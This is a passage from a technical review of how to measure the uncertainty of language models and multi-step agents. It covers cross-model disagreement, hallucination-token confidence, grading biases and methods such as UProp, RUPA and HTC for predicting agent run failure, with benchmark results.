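The variation among one model's answers is labelled aleatoric uncertainty, and its disagreement with other models is labelled epistemic, though variation within one model can also come from missing knowledge. If the flight agent gives the same answer about the refund every time, its aleatoric uncertainty is zero. If other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to that answer, the epistemic uncertainty and the total are both 0.7.

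Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The total score's AUROC was higher by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, by 0.14 on questions within a conversation, and by 0.13 on German-to-English translation. Even among the 5% of answers with the least spread within the model, disagreement with other models was greater for wrong answers than for right ones. On SimpleQA, the total score raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

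The effect on selective answering was smaller. Discarding the least certain 20% of answers left accuracy on HotpotQA at 69.2% with the total score and 66.2% with the single-model score. On TriviaQA, the figures were 70.2% and 69.0%. On GSM8K's word problems, the total score did slightly worse than the single-model score. Disagreement between models is also less informative for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing summaries.

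Models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even across companies. Ding found a similar pattern in newer models. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same option on 10 of 14 questions.

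These figures are compatible with the 9.6% for Qwen and Llama, because that percentage includes questions that Llama answered correctly and is based on free-text answers, which can be wrong in many more ways. But if accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, cross-model checks may become less useful as models improve.

### Errors that make later tokens look certain

Once the flight agent invents a refund rule and writes "free cancellation within 24", the word "hours" is almost certain to follow. The word's high probability shows only that it fits the invented rule.

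Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured how well confidence scores detect hallucinated tokens in RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked the unsupported passages. They recomputed the logits for three Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B. Entropy separated the first token of an unsupported passage from supported tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the passage, every score they tried was only slightly better than guessing. The median passage was six to eight tokens long, so the scores could barely detect most of the hallucinated text. The first token was easy to detect in some responses and hard in others.

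An older paper, *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023), also found that confidence dips at the start of an error. In summaries by Flan-T5 XL, the token that begins a hallucination had an average probability of 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for non-hallucinated tokens. The paper's method checks each token's probability as the model writes and flags values below a threshold.

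Part of this pattern isn't specific to errors. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that, in five models, the later pieces of a word had higher average certainty than its first piece. An unsupported passage often begins with a new name or fact, where certainty would be lower even if the content were true, so position may account for some of the 0.8. Digits, symbols and punctuation also scored higher than ordinary words, so dates and prices can look certain merely because they are numbers.

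One remedy is to carry doubt forward from each token to the next. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) starts from the law of total probability:

$$P(t_i\ \text{true}) = P(t_i\ \text{true}\mid t_{i-1}\ \text{true})\,P(t_{i-1}\ \text{true}) + P(t_i\ \text{true}\mid t_{i-1}\ \text{false})\,P(t_{i-1}\ \text{false})$$

Suppose a model writes "24 hours", where "24" has a 20% chance of being right, and "hours" has a 95% chance of being right if "24" is right and no chance otherwise. Then "hours" has a 19% chance of being right (0.95 × 0.2), even though its token probability may be near 100%. The model doesn't output these conditional chances, so the method learns the dependence between neighboring tokens, using the model's attention weights as input.

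Scoring only the first token misses errors that enter later. For example, 1978 and 1987 both start with "19". In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), about 80% of the errors on questions whose answers the models knew started with the right first token and went wrong afterward.

Correcting the first token also doesn't reliably correct the full answer. An intervention in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) made models begin with the right token in 83% to 93% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 31% to 38%.

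### How training changes confidence

After pretraining, developers tune a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Pretraining rewards probabilities that match the text, but preference tuning mainly rewards the preferred answer, so it can concentrate probability on one reply without making that reply more accurate. Simhi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report as earlier evidence that calibration worsens after this tuning.

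In their test with the child's request, about 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. Llama and Gemma changed in the same direction. A developer who sets a threshold on a base model should therefore set it again after tuning.

Written reasoning had a better effect in Ding's study. On GPQA Diamond, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason before answering raised the accuracy of its majority answers from 52% to 58% and lowered the expected calibration error of sample agreement from 0.30 to 0.22. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, the share that were wrong fell from 39% to 28%. The improvement in ranking was borderline on GPQA and negligible on AIME.

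Reasoning doesn't eliminate consistent errors, however. Ding ran a smaller test on 48 GPQA questions with Claude models, which reasoned internally even when asked for a direct answer. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement among its answers on 88% of the questions, and was wrong on 36% of those. Sonnet 4.6's answers agreed less often but were more accurate overall. Neither test varied how long a model reasoned, so they don't show whether longer reasoning makes calibration worse.

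Developers can also train a model to state its confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), this training changed the model's predictions far more per token for the confidence digits than for ordinary reasoning text. The analyses don't prove that the stated number is the true chance of a right answer, so a developer still has to compare it with how often the model's answers are right.

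### Tests that make scores look better than they are

To calculate AUROC, researchers must label each answer right or wrong, and many use a program that compares it with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Yes, within 24 hours" and the agent gives the same answer in a 20-word sentence. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, combines the share of the reference that appears in the answer, 4 out of 4, with the share of the answer that matches the reference, 4 out of 20. The result is 0.33, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the program marks the correct answer wrong.

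Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer, so a long answer gets a low confidence score. If the answer is also labeled wrong only because of its length, the score appears to have predicted an error.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that biases shared by the grader and the uncertainty score distort AUROC. Random grading errors move every method's AUROC toward 0.5, but errors that correlate with a score favor some methods over others. They tested eight uncertainty scores on four models and four datasets using seven grading methods, and the scores' ranking depended on the grading method. Answer length alone was competitive when the grader compared words or embeddings, but it ranked last when a language model judged the answers.

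Language-model judges also agreed most closely with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend using these judges after checking them against human labels for the task at hand. If the same model judges the answers and produces the confidence scores, its judgments and scores could share a new bias.

Gabriel and Wang used a language-model judge and tested for length separately. After they accounted for correctness, first-token confidence had almost no correlation with answer length on PopQA. On TriviaQA, a small correlation of about −0.18 remained for Llama and Mistral.

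A detector can also succeed by recognizing hard questions, without measuring what the model knows. If a model does well on science and badly on history, a detector can learn to flag history questions. It can also learn that yes-or-no questions are easier to guess. Incomplete answer keys add to the problem. One dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as hallucinations.

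Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier used question representations from sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. It had no information about Llama's internal state, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

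They then split ParaRel, a set of factual questions, so that the training and test questions covered different subjects:

| Detector | AUROC, same subjects | AUROC, new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| First-token confidence | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| First-token confidence, one-word answer | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Probe on Llama's activations | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Probe and confidence, one-word answer | 0.89 | 0.76 |

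The probe appeared to work very well but did worse when the subjects changed. The remedy in the third and fifth rows is to ask the model for a one-word answer, which concentrates its uncertainty in the first token. This helped on new subjects but is hard to apply when the task requires a longer answer.

Seo and colleagues estimate how much the model's own knowledge contributes by subtracting the question-only AUROC from the probe's. The estimate is rough because information from the question overlaps with the model's knowledge, and AUROC cannot exceed 1. A detector that recognizes hard subjects can still be useful if the agent's questions resemble the detector's training data. It becomes risky when a developer trains it on flight questions and then uses it for visa questions.

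### What low and high scores justify

A low score is a reason to check an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong. The model may be choosing between two correct wordings, or the question may be ambiguous. Simhi and colleagues found many correct low-certainty answers to questions the models had already answered correctly six times.

Low agreement among samples can help a developer decide where to use more compute. In a simulation with Ding's data, stopping once the samples reached a consensus cut the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 without increasing errors. But passing uncertain questions from smaller to larger GPT-4.1 models gave at most 36% accuracy, while using GPT-4.1 mini throughout gave 40%, because the full GPT-4.1 was no more accurate on these questions. Passing on a low-scoring question is justified only if the next model, tool or person is more likely to get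 it right.

A high score shows that the model would probably give the same answer again. To decide how far to trust that answer, a developer has to measure how often similar high-scoring answers have been wrong. For the flight agent, the developer could check 100 randomly chosen high-scoring answers about refunds against the airline's rules. If none is wrong, the error rate for such answers is probably below about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 checks without an error. A new model or a different type of question would require new checks.

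## How does uncertainty carry over from one step to the next?

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of getting 50 steps in a row right. At 95% per step, the chance is about 8%. A developer could score a whole run the same way, by multiplying the confidence scores of its steps.

Errors within a run are rarely independent, though. If the flight agent writes 21 May for 12 May, its search, its choice of flight and its booking will all be wrong. When each of 50 steps is right 99% of the time, the chance of getting them all right can be anywhere from 50%, if no run contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs.

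### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

Lin and colleagues distinguish the calibration of steps from the calibration of runs. A step score is calibrated if it matches how often steps achieve their local goal, such as searching for the right dates. A run score is calibrated if, at each checkpoint, it matches how often the runs that reach that checkpoint go on to complete the task.

Calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated run. Suppose an agent always takes two steps, and one toss of a fair coin decides whether each succeeds. Each step succeeds half the time, so a constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each, and multiplying the two scores gives a 0.25 chance that both succeed. The true chance is 0.5 if both steps succeed only on heads, and 0 if step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails.

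For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$, a correlation of 1 adds 0.25 to the product and a correlation of −1 subtracts 0.25, which gives the two coin results. For two steps that are each right 90% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance that both are right from 0.81 to 0.855.

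In longer runs, the correlations between pairs of steps no longer determine the answer. An exact formula still exists, but it multiplies conditional probabilities. If $Y_t = 1$ means that step $t$ succeeds, the chance $R$ that all $T$ steps succeed is

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t-1 \text{ all succeeded}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t)$$

where $\lambda_t$, the hazard, is the chance that step $t$ fails when everything before it went right.

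Suppose the flight agent searches for the right dates 90% of the time. With the right dates it books the right flight 95% of the time, and with the wrong dates it never does. By the exact formula, the chance that both steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Since a correct booking requires a correct search, 85.5% is also the overall success rate of the booking step. Multiplying the two steps' overall success rates gives 0.9 × 0.855, or about 77%, which is too low because it counts the date error twice.

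Overconfidence, by contrast, makes the product too high. If an agent's steps each succeed 90% of the time but it gives each a score of 0.95, the product over 20 independent steps is 0.36, while the true chance that all 20 succeed is 0.12. The product of an agent's stated scores can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether overconfidence or dependence has the larger effect.

### How strongly steps depend on each other

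To measure this dependence, Lin and colleagues first gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chains of four unrelated questions, either in one shared conversation or in separate ones. The questions came from GSM8K (word problems) and TriviaQA, with 150 chains for each combination of dataset and conversation setup. Errors were almost uncorrelated in three of the four combinations. For word problems in a shared conversation, the average correlation was 0.09 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.16), which is weak evidence of dependence because it was the only positive result in four tests.

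In that combination, the model answered all four questions correctly in 42% of chains. Multiplying its actual accuracy on each question gave an estimate of 37%, slightly too low, as expected with positive correlation. Multiplying its stated confidence scores gave 84%. Overconfidence raised the estimate by about 47 percentage points, while ignoring dependence lowered it by 5.

An agent's steps depend on each other mainly because later steps use the results of earlier ones, and a test with unrelated questions leaves this out. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a task. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes and Llama-3.1-8B played 416, both repeating the same 134 games several times. A built-in expert planner calculated how many steps remained to the goal, so the researchers could automatically label each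 step right or wrong.

They then measured the correlation between a step's success and the success of every step before it. Hard games could produce such a correlation by themselves, because all their steps tend to go badly, so the researchers compared repeats of the same game. The result depended heavily on what counted as a right step:

| A step counts as right if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
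| It doesn't move the agent further from the goal | 0.04 | 0.02 (interval includes zero) |
| The environment allows the action | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| It moves the agent closer to the goal | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Even a small correlation matters late in a run. If $p_k$ is the overall success rate of step $k$, $q_k$ its success rate after a clean start, $R_{k-1}$ the chance of that clean start and $\rho_k$ the correlation, then

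$$q_k = p_k + \rho_k\sqrt{\frac{p_k\,(1-p_k)\,(1-R_{k-1})}{R_{k-1}}}$$

Suppose a step succeeds 90% of the time, and its success has a correlation of 0.1 with the run being error-free up to that point. Having no earlier errors then raises the step's chance of success by 3 percentage points if half of all runs are still error-free, and by 9 points if only a tenth are. Under the most lenient definition of a correct step, Qwen completed 20 steps without an error 62% of the time, while multiplying its step success rates gives 49%. At 50 steps, the actual rate was 27%, compared with a predicted 14%.

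Some of this gap probably comes from differences between games. When the comparison wasn't restricted to repeats of the same game, Qwen's correlation on the lenient definition was 0.08, about twice the figure in the table. A developer who only wants to predict success can use the correlation both between and within games, but only the correlation within each game suggests that one error leads to another.

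Estimating the hazard directly requires many labelled runs. With a constant hazard of 5%, only about 77 of 1,000 runs would still be free of errors after 50 steps, so there would be little data on later steps.

### What changes when the agent can retry

The exact formula gives the chance of completing the task only if any failed step ruins the run. Many agents can repeat a failed search or correct a wrong date. Suppose each of 50 independent steps fails 2% of the time. Without repairs, the agent succeeds in 36% of runs. If it detects and fully repairs half of its errors, the effective failure rate is 1% per step and it succeeds in 61% of runs.

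One way to keep the product valid is to count a step as successful whenever the run can still succeed after it. In the coin example where step 2 fails whenever step 1 succeeds, step 1 would then never count as successful, so its score of 0.5 would no longer be calibrated. But nobody can observe during a run whether success is still possible, and estimating it is as hard as the original problem.

A method by Tran-Truong and Le, which Lin and colleagues describe, allows for repairs by treating the run as a Markov chain. The agent moves between a few states with fixed probabilities until it reaches final success or final failure. For example, suppose an agent that is on track finishes at the next step 20% of the time, goes off track 10% of the time and otherwise stays on track. An agent that is off track recovers 30% of the time, fails for good 10% of the time and otherwise stays off track.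 If $r_{\text{on}}$ and $r_{\text{off}}$ are the chances of eventual success from each state, then

$$r_{\text{on}} = 0.2 + 0.7\,r_{\text{on}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{off}}, \qquad r_{\text{off}} = 0.3\,r_{\text{on}} + 0.6\,r_{\text{off}}$$

Solving the equations gives the agent an 89% chance of success when it is on track and a 67% chance when it is off track. If it could never recover from going off track, its chance of success when on track would fall to 67%. The equations assume no limit on the number of steps, so they overstate the chance of success for an agent with a tight limit on steps.

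The budget may matter a lot. In ALFWorld episodes that contained an error, the first error came after 35% of the steps on average for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Both models' confidence in that step averaged about 0.85. After about 60% of these first errors, the agent later got at least as close to the goal as it had been before the error. Yet only 10% of Qwen's episodes with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded.

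Lin and colleagues attribute the lower success rate in episodes with an error to the steps that agents used to undo its effects. Their totals imply that agents succeeded in about 78% of error-free episodes with Qwen and 71% with Llama. Hard games could explain part of the gap between episodes with and without errors, since they make both errors and failure more likely.

### Uncertainty about users and tools

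A flight agent's run also depends on the replies it gets. Oh and colleagues therefore add up the uncertainty of actions and observations. In the notation introduced earlier, with action $A_i$, observation $O_i$ and state $E_i$ at turn $i$, the total uncertainty of a run is

$$U_{\text{total}} = U(E_0,O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1}) + U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\big]$$

The term before the sum covers the task and the user's opening request. The uncertainty $U$ can be entropy or the negative logarithm of a probability. With the logarithm, a search call with probability 0.9 adds 0.15 bits, and a user reply with probability 0.25 adds 2 bits. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and each probability is conditional on what came before, so the formula allows for dependence between turns.

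However, the total measures how predictable the record was, not how likely the run is to succeed. If two flights suit the user equally well and the agent picks one at random, the choice adds 1 bit to the total but no risk of failure. Lin and colleagues make the same objection to adding up entropies.

The observation terms are also hard to estimate, because the agent's model doesn't produce the user's messages or the database's replies. The probabilities it assigns to them are unreliable estimates, since people and databases don't write the way it does. Oh and colleagues checked this on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the user. The agent's model assigned markedly different probabilities to the user's messages than the model that wrote them did. The researchers suggest training or prompting a separate model to predict the environment's replies.

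A larger problem with summing uncertainty across steps is that the total can't fall, since no term is negative, even when the agent gathers information that reduces its uncertainty. Suppose the user wants one of four equally likely dates, and the agent asks which one. The reply adds 2 bits to the total because it could have been any of the four, but the agent's uncertainty about which date to book has fallen from 2 bits to zero. An agent that confidently assumes a date adds almost nothing to the total, so it looks more reliable than one that asks.

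Averaging the uncertainty over turns doesn't solve this. Oh and colleagues tracked the average uncertainty of actions in τ²-bench runs by GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. It didn't clearly separate successful runs from failed ones, and on telecom tasks it fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs. They recommend a score that distinguishes questions and look-ups from other actions, so that useful information can lower the estimate.

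### Weighting the steps that matter

Several simpler rules turn step scores into one score for the run. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the last, average or lowest step confidence. Suppose the flight agent's four steps have scores of 0.95, 0.50, 0.95 and 0.95, with the doubt at the travel date:

| Rule | Score for the run |
|---|---|
| Product | 0.43 |
| Lowest | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.84 |
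| Last | 0.95 |

The last score is high even if the date is wrong, because by then the agent is only reporting a confirmation code. The lowest score reflects doubt about the date but, like the lowest token probability, it also falls when the doubt is harmless.

SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, weights each step's uncertainty according to the situation. The run's uncertainty is $\sum_t w_t u_t$, where $u_t$ is the uncertainty of step $t$ and $w_t$ is its weight. For example, if a run consists of a greeting, a date and a confirmation with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, equal weights give 0.23. Giving the date 80% of the weight and the other steps 10% each raises the result to 0.42.

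Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, compared SAUP with entropy over the whole run for six open-weight models on three agent benchmarks. SAUP had the higher average AUROC for every model, but by only 0.004 to 0.050.

SAUP learns its weights with a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from visible signals. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *UProp* that this training requires correct answers from the same kind of task the developer will use the method on. A travel company, for example, would first have to label a set of its own agent's runs.

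### Doubt inherited from earlier decisions

Duan and colleagues divide the uncertainty of each decision into two parts. For decision $y_t$ on task $x$,

$$H(y_t\mid x) = \underbrace{H(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},x)}_{\text{intrinsic}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(y_t;y_i\mid y_{i+1:t-1},x)}_{\text{extrinsic}}$$

Intrinsic uncertainty remains once the earlier decisions are fixed, while extrinsic uncertainty arises because those decisions could have been different. Suppose the agent is equally likely to search for 12 May or 21 May, and then always books the date it searched for. Given the search, the booking date is certain, so its intrinsic uncertainty is zero. But across repeated runs the booking date is split evenly, so it has 1 bit of extrinsic uncertainty from the search. A score computed only from the booking call would miss that extrinsic uncertainty.

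Calculating the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every possible sequence of decisions. UProp samples instead:

1. At each step, the model proposes ten decisions.
2. The method picks one of them at random, carries it out and continues from there to the end of the run.
3. It repeats the whole run ten times.
4. For each step, it adds the intrinsic uncertainty of the proposals to an estimate of what they inherit from earlier steps.

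The estimate in the last step depends on how much the earlier proposals differed from the one the agent carried out. If all ten proposals were nearly identical, little uncertainty carries over to the next decision. The method then normalises for the number of steps so that long runs don't automatically look more uncertain.

The final formula for the inherited uncertainty compares only the text of the earlier proposals, so it counts differences between them even if they didn't affect the current decision. For example, if the agent was uncertain which of two harmless greetings to use, UProp would carry that uncertainty forward too.

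On operating-system tasks, UProp's AUROC averaged 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.748 for the best single-step method, which averaged each step's predictive entropy. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts, the averages were 0.628 and 0.593. After the first few steps, most of the estimated uncertainty was inherited from earlier steps.

Removing the inherited part from UProp lowered AUROC on the operating-system tasks by 0.04 to 0.07. The comparison with predictive entropy makes the inherited part look less important, because that simpler score has no inherited part and its AUROC was only 0.023 lower than UProp's.

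The default settings require 100 proposals for each step of a run (500 for a five-step run) and ten complete runs in the environment. Repeated runs are practical only where the agent's actions have no lasting effects.

### Following the links between steps

A step can depend more on a much earlier step than on the one just before it. The flight agent's payment depends on the date it set, but it might discuss seats and luggage for ten turns in between. Ma and colleagues' method, RUPA (Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents), therefore represents a run as a graph. Its nodes are messages, reasoning steps, tool calls and observations, and its links record how later events relate to earlier ones.

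Simple text comparisons determine the type of each link, and each type has a preset strength. A repeated action gets 0.95, feedback about an error 0.85, the latest message from the user or environment 0.75, and the previous step only 0.35. Two other types cover steps that extend or replace earlier work, and a separate score measures how far the current step has drifted from the user's goal.

RUPA first assigns each node a local uncertainty. For the agent's own text this is entropy, and for tools it reflects visible problems, such as an empty or conflicting response. RUPA then takes a weighted average of the uncertainty at linked earlier nodes, reducing the weight by 20% for each further step back. For example, if the current step has a link of strength 0.85 to an error message with uncertainty 0.8, and a link of strength 0.35 to an ordinary step with uncertainty 0.2, the inherited uncertainty,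 all else equal, is (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2) / 1.2, or about 0.63. A plain average would give 0.5. RUPA combines this inherited value with a fading average of the uncertainty at all earlier steps, then adds the current step's own uncertainty.

The table gives AUROC for telling successful runs from failed ones, averaged over customer service (τ²-bench), work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2) and general assistance (GAIA):

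| Model | Entropy | SAUP | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

RUPA had the best average for every model, but the choice of model made far more difference than the choice of method. UProp did better than RUPA on some tests, such as τ²-bench with GPT-OSS-120B, where it reached 0.716 and RUPA 0.577.

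The graph's links themselves seem to help. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing the graph with a random one lowered RUPA's average from 0.718 to 0.681, about as much as removing the graph did. The graph may be most useful for detecting confident failures. Among MiniMax's GAIA runs with similarly low entropy, scores based on token probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.5, while RUPA reached about 0.85. Repeated actions and failed tool calls can indicate a problem even when the model assigns high probability to every token it writes.

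Setting the link strengths in advance is a weakness because a repeated action isn't always a bad sign. An agent that checks a price twice before paying is being careful, but the method may treat the second check as strongly linked to earlier uncertainty.

### Learning from whole runs

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, don't specify how doubt passes between steps. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), learns from finished runs which patterns of token probabilities tend to precede failure. It summarises each run in 48 numbers, which fall into four groups:

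- changes between steps, such as a sudden drop in confidence
- variation within a step
- confidence at the start and end of the run
- the number and length of the steps

A logistic model multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of success. One version uses all 48 numbers, and a reduced version sets the weights of the less useful ones to zero. A simple model suits the small amount of training data, which is limited because each example is a complete run that someone has to label. With 100 to 400 labelled runs on SimpleQA, HTC had lower and steadier errors than neural networks that took the probabilities directly as input.

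The table compares the reduced version with the last step's average token log-probability after temperature scaling, which adjusts overconfident scores with one fitted number. The agents could write and run Python code to use tools. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a very hard test across many subjects.

| Test set | ECE, last step | ECE, HTC | AUROC, last step | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
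| GPQA | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.436 | 0.031 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

On HLE, the calibration error almost disappeared but the ranking barely improved. The agents failed most of these questions, and a model trained on labelled runs can learn to give low scores to all runs without getting much better at identifying the few successes. On GPQA and SimpleQA, the larger gain was in ranking, so the pattern of the whole run carried information that the last step lacked.

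Lin and colleagues found a similar benefit on their chains of four questions. A logistic model that used only the mean, lowest, highest and product of the stated scores, plus the number of steps, reduced the calibration error for whole chains from 0.36–0.53 to 0.04–0.18. It had no information about dependence between steps, so it mainly corrected the language model's overconfidence.

HTC requires token probabilities for the entire run, which rules out models that don't return them. It also needs labelled runs, although Zhang and colleagues report that a version trained on several datasets had the lowest calibration error on GAIA, which wasn't among them. They tested scores for completed runs. To stop a wrong booking, a developer would have to fit HTC to unfinished runs, using only the steps before the agent pays.

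## Do these scores predict whether an agent's run will fail?

In most tests so far, these scores predict failure only modestly. On customer-service and tool-use tasks, scores that need no training usually separate successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.7, and counting the agent's turns often works about as well. A few results are much higher, including an AUROC of 0.97 in a simulated household, but that score uses the agent's confidence at the last step.

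### Averaging a score over the run

Oh and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on the retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They averaged each of three scores over the run: the negative log-probability of the agent's tokens, the entropy of its token choices and its verbalized confidence. The table gives each score's AUROC for predicting the run's outcome.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | Log-probability | Entropy | Verbalized confidence |
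|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The scores had a statistically significant correlation with success only for GPT-4.1 on telecom. Kimi's telecom results look similar, but Kimi failed only about four of the 114 tasks, so a single run could noticeably change the results.

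A single label for the whole run also can't show whether a score rose at the right moment. Only four of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed label every turn, so most researchers can test a score only against the final outcome.

### Other ways of combining turns

Averaging is only one option, and Bouchard and Chauhan compared several, using GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. Each model attempted 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL-v4), a test of tool use, and 114 retail, 114 telecom and 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench. The models did each task once, at a temperature of zero. A run counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's own checks, such as comparing the final database with the correct one.

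The researchers scored each turn by sequence probability, by the geometric mean of its token probabilities and by entropy. To score a whole run, they took the first turn's score, the last turn's, the lowest or the average. That gave 12 ways to score a run, each tested on 20 combinations of model and dataset, for 240 results. In 91 of them, AUROC was below 0.5, meaning failed runs tended to get higher confidence than successful ones. Most of these could be noise, but 21 had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5, and useless scores would produce only about six by chance.

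The most striking case is Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, where averaging sequence probability over the turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23. Message length can't fully explain this, because the first turn's geometric mean, which adjusts for length, also scored 0.23.

Reversing the score wouldn't fix this, because low confidence predicts failure on some tasks and success on others. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest geometric mean of any turn had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail and 0.24 on telecom. Using it to discard the least confident runs would have raised the success rate of the remaining retail runs, but on telecom it would have worked worse than discarding runs at random.

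More elaborate weighting didn't help either. Bouchard and Chauhan adapted SAUP, which weights steps by situation, to their data, and the best version averaged 0.43 over the 15 combinations from τ²-bench. They don't count this as a test of the original method, which needs separate records of the agent's thoughts and labels for its situation.

### Asking the agent, or running it again

Bouchard and Chauhan also had each model judge its own transcript, using P(True) and verbalized confidence, and ran every task three more times at a temperature of 0.7 to see whether the results agreed. The table summarises each type of score:

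| Type of score | Scores compared | Average AUROC of the best one | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Same actions across reruns | 4 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Same final message across reruns | 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Same outcome across reruns, judged by another model | 1 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

These averages use the best score of each type for each combination of model and dataset, chosen after the results were known. That favours types with many scores. Suppose 12 useless scores have a true AUROC of 0.5 and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 12 will average about 0.58, while the best of two will average about 0.53. The effect is smaller for real scores because they are correlated. However, a developer still has to choose a score before knowing which one will work.

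A fairer comparison fixes the score in advance. The next table averages Bouchard and Chauhan's results over the 15 τ²-bench combinations:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same outcome across three reruns | 0.68 |
| Fewer turns | 0.66 |
| Fewer tool calls | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.59 |
| Best single token-probability score | 0.53 |

Counting turns predicted failure better than asking the model did, and almost as well as running the task three more times. This is partly because the benchmark fails any run that reaches the step limit. Like the other scores in the table, the turn count is final only once the run has ended.

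Self-assessment was much more useful on BFCL-v4 than on airline tasks. P(True) had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models on BFCL-v4, but ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks. A model's success rate doesn't indicate whether its self-assessment will work. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 each completed 74% of the airline tasks, but P(True) had an AUROC of 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for MiniMax-M3.

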